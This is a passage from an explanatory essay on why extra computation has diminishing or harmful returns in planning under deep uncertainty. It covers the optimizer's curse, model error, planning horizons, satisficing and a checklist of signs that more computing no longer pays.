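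In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity, objecting that the test compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The institute acknowledges that it has to adjust for the difference with a statistical extrapolation, which becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new human round for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons on the forecasting site Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025, but those bots are now more than a year old. Rough parity seems the best guess for now.

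Systems that match human forecasters may still have information left to extract. The market price, which ForecastBench gives to forecasters on its market questions, is a harder benchmark. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests, and that 442 had done worse. The prices may already reflect most of what can be learned from the public record. They may also leave out information that today's systems still can't find, in which case a stronger system would start to beat the price.

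A test like this can score only questions whose answers are already known. It provides little evidence about forecasts of technologies that nobody has built, for which planners have few comparable cases.

### Which model uncertainty is irreducible

Uncertainty that a planner calls irreducible is often irreducible only under the planner's method. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the line between randomness and ignorance depends on the context. Lola's good grades look random to somebody who has only the survey, but they might look less random to somebody who also knows about the neighbour.

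*Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in AI agents, similarly argues that an error that no amount of data removes within one class of models may disappear if the researcher switches to a better class. The Freshman's structural model error, for example, would disappear if he let his coefficient depend on the number of fish in the right way. More computing makes it practical to try richer classes of models, so planners shouldn't call this kind of error irreducible until someone has searched well beyond their usual equations.

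Uncertainty is irreducible when rival models predict different results for the action the planner is considering, but give the same probability to everything it could observe before committing, including any new observations it has time to make. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then always 1, so the evidence can't favor either model. A reasoner can still prefer the simpler model, as Solomonoff induction does, but this relies on an assumption about the world that its data haven't tested.

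By this standard, the town's uncertainty about its lake is irreducible if the only way to find the threshold is to cross it, which would risk the lake. But the town might learn enough beforehand if it could measure how pollution builds up in the lake bed or study a similar lake that has already collapsed.

Computing can help the town choose what to measure. Young gives a formula for the value of an observation and shows that the observation that reveals most about the hidden cause isn't always the one that most improves the prediction. For this town, a few well-chosen samples from the lake bed could be worth more than another century of records from years when it released less than 6.

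## Where extra computation stops helping and where it does harm

The town with the lake could spend the same money on computing time instead of samples. More simulation quickly shrinks some parts of the gap but doesn't reduce others, so the better purchase depends on what causes most of the town's gap.

### Splitting the gap into four parts

Measured against perfect foresight, a planner's gap is the sum of four differences in average real payoff.

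| Part of the gap | Payoff of | Minus payoff of | Effect of more simulation and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information floor | Perfect foresight | Best strategy for the true probabilities | None |
| Loss from model error | Best strategy for the true probabilities | Strategy that does best in the planner's models after unlimited search and simulation | None |
| Sampling error | Strategy that does best in the planner's models | Strategy that does best in the futures the planner simulated | Shrinks with the number of futures |
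| Search error | Strategy that does best in the simulated futures | Strategy the planner finds | Shrinks at a rate that depends on the problem |

Each row starts from the payoff where the row above ended, so the parts add up to the whole gap. The loss from model error covers both model uncertainty and structural model error. Better inference from existing records can still reduce this loss.

An invented example shows how the parts behave. Suppose a planner simulates *N* futures and increases the size of its search tenfold *k* times, and that each tenfold increase halves the search error:

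gap = 4 + 3 + 10/√*N* + 8/2^*k*.

| *N* | *k* | Information floor | Model error | Sampling error | Search error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.125 | about 7.1 |

If the planner tests every strategy in every future, each row takes 100,000 times as much computing as the row above. The first increase narrows the gap by 7.9, the second narrows it by about 1, and all further increases combined could narrow it by less than 0.14.

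Measured against the optimum for the true probabilities, the gap no longer includes the floor of 4, and it falls from 12 to 4.1 to 3.1 with more computation. Computation has then closed about three quarters of the gap, and nearly all of the rest is model error. Both sides of the dispute could find support in these figures, which is a reason not to read much into them. A real planner can also use its own simulations to estimate its sampling error, but not the model error of 3.

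The formula also treats the parts as independent, but in real problems a larger search can increase the loss from a wrong model, and sampling error and search error can even be negative. If the models are wrong, the strategy that scores best in them may do worse in the real world than one a less thorough search would have found.

### How quickly more runs help

Sampling error is easy to reduce with more computation. If a strategy's payoff varies between futures with a standard deviation σ, the average over *N* randomly chosen futures has a typical error of σ/√*N*. With a standard deviation of 30, that is 3 after 100 futures and 0.3 after 10,000, so each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs.

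Comparing more strategies takes relatively few extra futures. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 100, and the planner wants to be 95% sure that every strategy's estimated average payoff is within 1 point of its true average in the model. A standard bound shows that about 30,000 futures are enough for ten strategies and about 99,000 for ten million.

Rare disasters are harder to detect by sampling. If a strategy fails in one future in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 futures has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Still, a planner with massive computing power could make ordinary sampling error negligible.

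There is no general rate at which search error falls as computation increases. Planning is easiest when the planner knows the probabilities, observes everything that matters and can work backwards from the last stage. In 1987 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that even this problem belongs to a class that probably can't be divided efficiently among many processors, so a million machines may not finish it much sooner than a thousand.

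Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that planning over many stages is PSPACE-complete when the planner sees only part of the system's state. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and computer scientists believe that no method can solve all of them in a reasonable time. A planner that doesn't know which model is true has this kind of problem, because the true model is part of the state it can't see. They showed that even after unlimited preparation, probably no efficient program could carry out the best strategy in every case. If the plan has no final stage, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists.

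These results concern the exact optimum in the hardest cases, and approximate searches have done well on rivers and lakes. But the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of stages a planner looks ahead. Suppose the planner considers two actions at each stage and simulates ten possible outcomes of each. With 20 branches per stage, there are 3.2 million paths over five stages and about 10 trillion over ten. A computer a thousand times faster would let the planner look only about 2.3 stages further ahead in the same time.

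### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the strategy with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if the analysis doesn't overestimate any strategy on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that an analysis does not, on average, underrate the strategy it chooses. The chosen strategy has an estimate at least as high as the truly best strategy's and a true value no higher, so the analysis overrates it by at least as much as it overrates the best one. The error on the best strategy averages zero, so the error on the chosen one averages zero or more.

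Suppose all the strategies have the same true value, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average with three strategies and by 1.54 with ten. The curse is weaker if some strategies are clearly better than others. With three strategies whose true values are 1 apart, the overestimate averages 0.54, and the planner picks the best one 73% of the time. When the values are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These overestimates are corrections from Smith and Winkler (2007), because those in the original paper were too low. Errors that strategies share also matter less. If an overly high demand forecast raises the estimates for all the plants equally, the company is disappointed but still builds the right plant.

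Smith and Winkler define a strategy's true value as the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. More computing therefore removes the part of the optimizer's curse that comes from too few simulations. It doesn't remove the part that comes from a wrong model, and it makes that part worse by adding candidate strategies.

Suppose the strategies' true values and the model's errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The computer calculates every strategy's value under the model without sampling error, then picks the strategy with the highest estimate.

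| Candidates | True value of the best one | Model's estimate for the chosen one | True value of the chosen one | Gap between best and chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 1.42 |

True values and errors vary by the same amount, so the winner's high estimate is half real and half error. Extra search is still worthwhile because the chosen strategy keeps improving. But it always achieves about 71% of what the best candidate would, so the gap between them widens from 0.45 to 1.42 as the search grows.

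In this example, more computation can substitute for a better model. With 1,000 candidates, halving the model's errors would raise the result from 2.29 to 2.90, and so would testing about thirty times as many candidates with the original model. This works only because the example always has better strategies left to find, whereas a company can't find a plant that earns more than its market will pay.

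### When errors have heavier tails

The example also assumes that huge errors are as rare as hugely valuable strategies. If errors have heavier tails, so that huge errors are much more common than huge values, a very high estimate is mostly error.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 depends on a fault in the model, such as a pump that runs without electricity in the simulation. The model overrates these candidates by widely varying amounts, in the hundreds, and their true values are no better than those of the other candidates. Everything else is as before.

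| Candidates | Chance that none depends on the fault | Average true value of the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.00 |

Extra search does harm here. A planner that tests 10,000 candidate strategies almost always chooses one that depends on the fault, and does no better than if it had picked at random. If strategies that depend on the fault are worse than average, because a town needs its pumps, the planner does worse than random.

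The curse hardly matters when a few strategies are outstandingly good and the model's errors are modest, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to one of those strategies. Nobody can tell from the model alone whether those conditions hold.

Experiments with AI systems that improve their own instructions have measured how much selection inflates results. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models write four new versions of their instructions in each round. The program kept the version that scored highest on a small set of test questions if it beat the current one. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, judged by 600 other questions. In the main study, with 16 selection questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the other 600. With 256 selection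 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Hu and Tang also prove that more candidates can make results steadily worse. Suppose every proposed change lowers the true value by 1, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A single candidate then has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. The chance that at least one does is 50% with four candidates and 94% with 16. With 16 candidates, the planner therefore accepts a harmful change in nearly every round and records each one as a gain.

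The proof assumes new test questions in every round and no good proposals. In practice the damage was milder. Performance deteriorated in some exploratory runs but not in the later pre-registered ones, which reused their questions. One likely reason is that instructions chosen partly by luck have inflated scores on the reused questions, and later candidates have to beat those scores.

### Why shorter plans can win

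Using more computation to plan further ahead can also backfire. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 1,000 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem had ten situations, with two possible actions in each. An action earned a payoff and moved the planner to another situation at random, with probabilities that depended on the action.

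The planner had to estimate those probabilities from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions, then calculated the best rule for the estimated model. How far ahead it looked depended on a discount factor γ. A payoff *t* steps away counted for γ^*t* of its value, which gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Jiang and colleagues then judged every rule in the true problem with γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps.

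By that standard, losses first fell and then rose as the planning horizon grew. The best γ for planning averaged less than about 0.65, a horizon of under three steps, rather than 0.99. More data reduced the losses and lengthened the best horizon. The computer solved every estimated model exactly, so the result wasn't due to search error.

The explanation resembles the optimizer's curse. A planner that cares only about the next payoff has one best rule, whatever the probabilities are. When it looks far enough ahead, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible rules could be best, depending on the probabilities, so errors in the estimates have many more ways to pick a wrong rule. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

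loss ≤ *R*(γ₀ − γ)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2*R*/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2*SAP*/δ)/(2*n*)].

Here *R* is the largest payoff per step, γ₀ is the true discount factor, *S* and *A* are the numbers of situations and actions, and *P* is the number of rules that could be best at γ. The term before the plus sign is the loss from being short-sighted, which falls as γ rises. The term after it is the loss from the inaccurate model, which rises with γ and is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*. Because *n* counts real observations of each action in each situation, simulating the estimated model a billion times doesn't increase it.

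Another of their experiments shows that extra computation helps when the planner has an accurate simulator. The task, a robot looking for valuable rocks, was too large to solve exactly, so the planner could only sample possible futures from its current position. The best planning depth was again intermediate, but it increased as the number of simulated sequences went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000, because each extra run of an accurate simulator is as good as an extra observation.

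Later work mostly supports the 2015 result and generalizes it. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced it and proved a bound for any set of strategies:

loss ≤ loss from leaving out better strategies + 2 × the model's largest error about any strategy in the set.

Adding strategies can only lower the loss from leaving some out, but it can also only raise the largest error. The earlier guarantee, that a strategy's actual regret exceeds its modelled regret by at most 2η, is therefore assured with the same η only while the set of strategies is fixed. A wider search may include strategies that the models describe badly, and these may require a larger η.

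Arumugam and colleagues found that planning for some random actions also reduced the loss, because a planner that allows for them can't tailor its strategy as closely to its model. Their calculations also show that the 2015 bound is so loose that it explains the direction of the effect but not its size. For the same kind of random problem, an intermediate horizon is best under the bound only with between about 50,000 and 900,000 observations of each action, whereas the effect appeared in the experiments with a few dozen short sequences.

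Good prior knowledge has much the same effect as more data. In *POMRL* (2022), planners that gave more weight to a correct starting belief about the probabilities lost less and could plan further ahead. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon for each situation by how much model error builds up around it, and learned good strategies faster than the methods it was compared with. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), Lefebvre and Durand found that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the planner sees only part of the situation.

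Standard measures of accuracy may not show how far ahead a model is safe to use. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of an AI model that predicts how an agent moves between two rooms. Versions with smaller one-step errors planned better for nearby goals. For distant goals, the version with the largest one-step errors planned best by far, and the other two ended up further from the goal than random actions. This is only a warning, because the study used one toy task and each of Singh's own results came from a single training run.

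Shortening the planning horizon helped in the 2015 experiments because the planners treated their estimated probabilities as certain. A planner that started from accurate beliefs and averaged over all the probabilities consistent with its data would have no reason to shorten its horizon. But it would need much more computation, and under deep uncertainty nobody can supply accurate starting beliefs.

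### Optima that exist only in the model

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes model-land, an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect, so the best strategy in the simulation is also the best one in reality. Thompson and Smith warn that anyone who tries to optimize anything about the future may be working in model-land. They also observe that researchers can explore it for as long as they have computing power.

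One of their examples illustrates how large the difference can be. Climate models gave a 90% range for the average global temperature in 2100, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling in it. That put the chance of a surprise at about one in three instead of one in ten. Thousands of hours of work had gone into the 90% range, and more runs would only have located its ends more precisely.

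Part of Thompson and Smith's argument relies on a strong form of the hawkmoth effect, which applies to the fish pond but which nobody has shown to hold for models in general. The warning about optima holds without that strong form, because ordinary errors also produce false optima through the optimizer's curse.

Thompson and Smith's blanket suspicion of optimizing also goes too far. They themselves distinguish weather-like tasks, in which forecasters can compare many predictions with outcomes, from climate-like tasks, in which the outcome comes too late to help. In a weather-like task, a planner can learn how much to trust its optimum. For example, before a heatwave in Pakistan in 2018, aid agencies could rely on a forecast several days ahead because they knew its record at that range. In a climate-like task, Thompson and Smith would have experts estimate the chance that something outside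 the model will matter. The experts can be wrong, but using their estimate is better than assuming the chance is zero.

### Correcting estimates, holding models back and settling for enough

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat a high estimate with some skepticism. The planner starts with a belief about how good strategies usually are and moves each estimate towards it, further if the estimate is less reliable. When values and errors are normally distributed,

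corrected estimate = usual value + [*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)] × (estimate − usual value),

where *s* is the standard deviation of true values and *e* is that of the errors. In the table of candidates, *s* and *e* are equal, so the correction cuts the winning estimate of 4.58 to 2.29, exactly what the strategy is worth on average.

If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the correction doesn't change their order, so the planner would still choose the same strategy. The correction helps the planner avoid overspending, or prefer a familiar option known to be worth 3, but it doesn't close the gap to the best candidate.

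The correction can change the ranking of strategies when the model describes some better than others. Suppose strategies are usually worth 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A novel strategy estimated at 80 with an error of 10 has a corrected estimate of 65. A familiar one estimated at 72 with an error of 5 has a corrected estimate of 67.6, so the planner should choose it. Correctly allowing for model error can therefore favour robust strategies without a separate robustness rule.

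With heavy-tailed errors, a planner making the right correction would dismiss an estimate in the hundreds as a probable fault, but to do this the planner must know that such faults occur. In the lecture *The Optimizer’s Curse*, Ben-Haim (2024) asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which is a serious objection under deep uncertainty. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) makes the related point that, in online experiments, such corrections are sensitive to the starting beliefs, arguably more so when the analyst looks only at winners.

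Another remedy is to keep some models out of the search and test the winning strategy on them. This can catch a strategy that relies on an error in one model, but not an error that all the models share. Suppose half of the variance in the models' errors is shared and half is specific to each model. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's estimated value is still 4.58 and its true value 2.29. A held-out model would estimate 3.44 on average, so the test reveals only half of the overestimate.

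How well the test works therefore depends on which models the planner holds back. According to *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), the method's central problem is choosing a finite sample from infinitely many possible models, and analysts should validate how they sample instead of validating each model. A held-out model also no longer provides an independent test once the planner has used it to reject a few winning strategies and resumed the search, because the next winner passes partly by luck.

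Held-out real data make a better test. Jiang and colleagues divided their observations into three parts, chose the horizon that did best on parts not used to build the model, and came close to the best fixed horizon for every amount of data. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 fresh questions removes the average exaggeration from a reported gain, though a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. Fresh data were less useful for improving the search. Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules they tried for accepting changes did better than keeping whatever scored higher.

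Ben-Haim's alternative is satisficing: the planner decides what result would be good enough and chooses the strategy that can tolerate the largest error and still deliver it. In a simple case,

robustness = (estimate − required result)/typical size of the error.

Suppose one strategy has an estimate of 100 with a typical error of 20, and another has an estimate of 85 with a typical error of 5. A planner that needs 70 should take the second, because its estimate exceeds 70 by 3 times its typical error, compared with 1.5 times for the first. A planner that needs more than 80 should take the first, which is more robust at that level.

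Ben-Haim says that, under fairly general conditions, the most robust strategy is also the most likely to succeed, so a planner can choose it without knowing the probabilities. For this formula, that is true if the errors of all the strategies follow the same pattern apart from their size. The planner must still know the relative sizes of the errors, which requires knowing something about how the models differ from the world. Searching a million candidates for the most robust one also brings back the optimizer's curse, because the winner will often be a strategy whose estimate is too high or whose error looks too small.

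Satisficing works better when the planner also stops searching. In the faulty-pump model, a planner that accepts the first candidate with an estimate above 2 tests about 13 candidates on average, and only about 1.3% of those it accepts depend on the fault. The accepted candidates have an average true value of 1.30, which is less than the 1.60 from picking the best of 100 but well above the 0.84 from picking the best of 1,000. A planner that doesn't know how common the faults are might well prefer this rule.

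### Signs that more computing no longer pays

A planner can check several things before it buys a larger computer:

- More futures don't change the choice. The planner can split its simulated futures into ten groups and rank the leading strategies separately in each. If the same strategy wins almost every time, sampling error is no longer deciding the matter, unless rare disasters are missing from all ten groups.
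- A tenfold larger search gains less than the models disagree by. If the search adds 0.5 to the modelled payoff, and two plausible models give estimates for the winner that are 3 apart, finding out which model is closer to the truth is probably worth more. Searches from different starting points should also reach similar results, since a single search may just be stuck.
- Results improve in the models used for the search but not in held-out models or real trials. If the held-out results are getting worse, the planner should go back to an earlier strategy.
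- The winning strategies become strange. An estimate far above anything on record, or one that collapses after a small change to the model, suggests that the search has found a fault. Somebody should work out why the strategy does so well before anyone relies on it.
- The modellers wouldn't use the extra computing on the current model. Thompson and Smith suggest asking what a team would do with a hundred times its resources. If the team would rather build a better model than refine the probabilities from the one it has, those probabilities are already more precise than they deserve to be.
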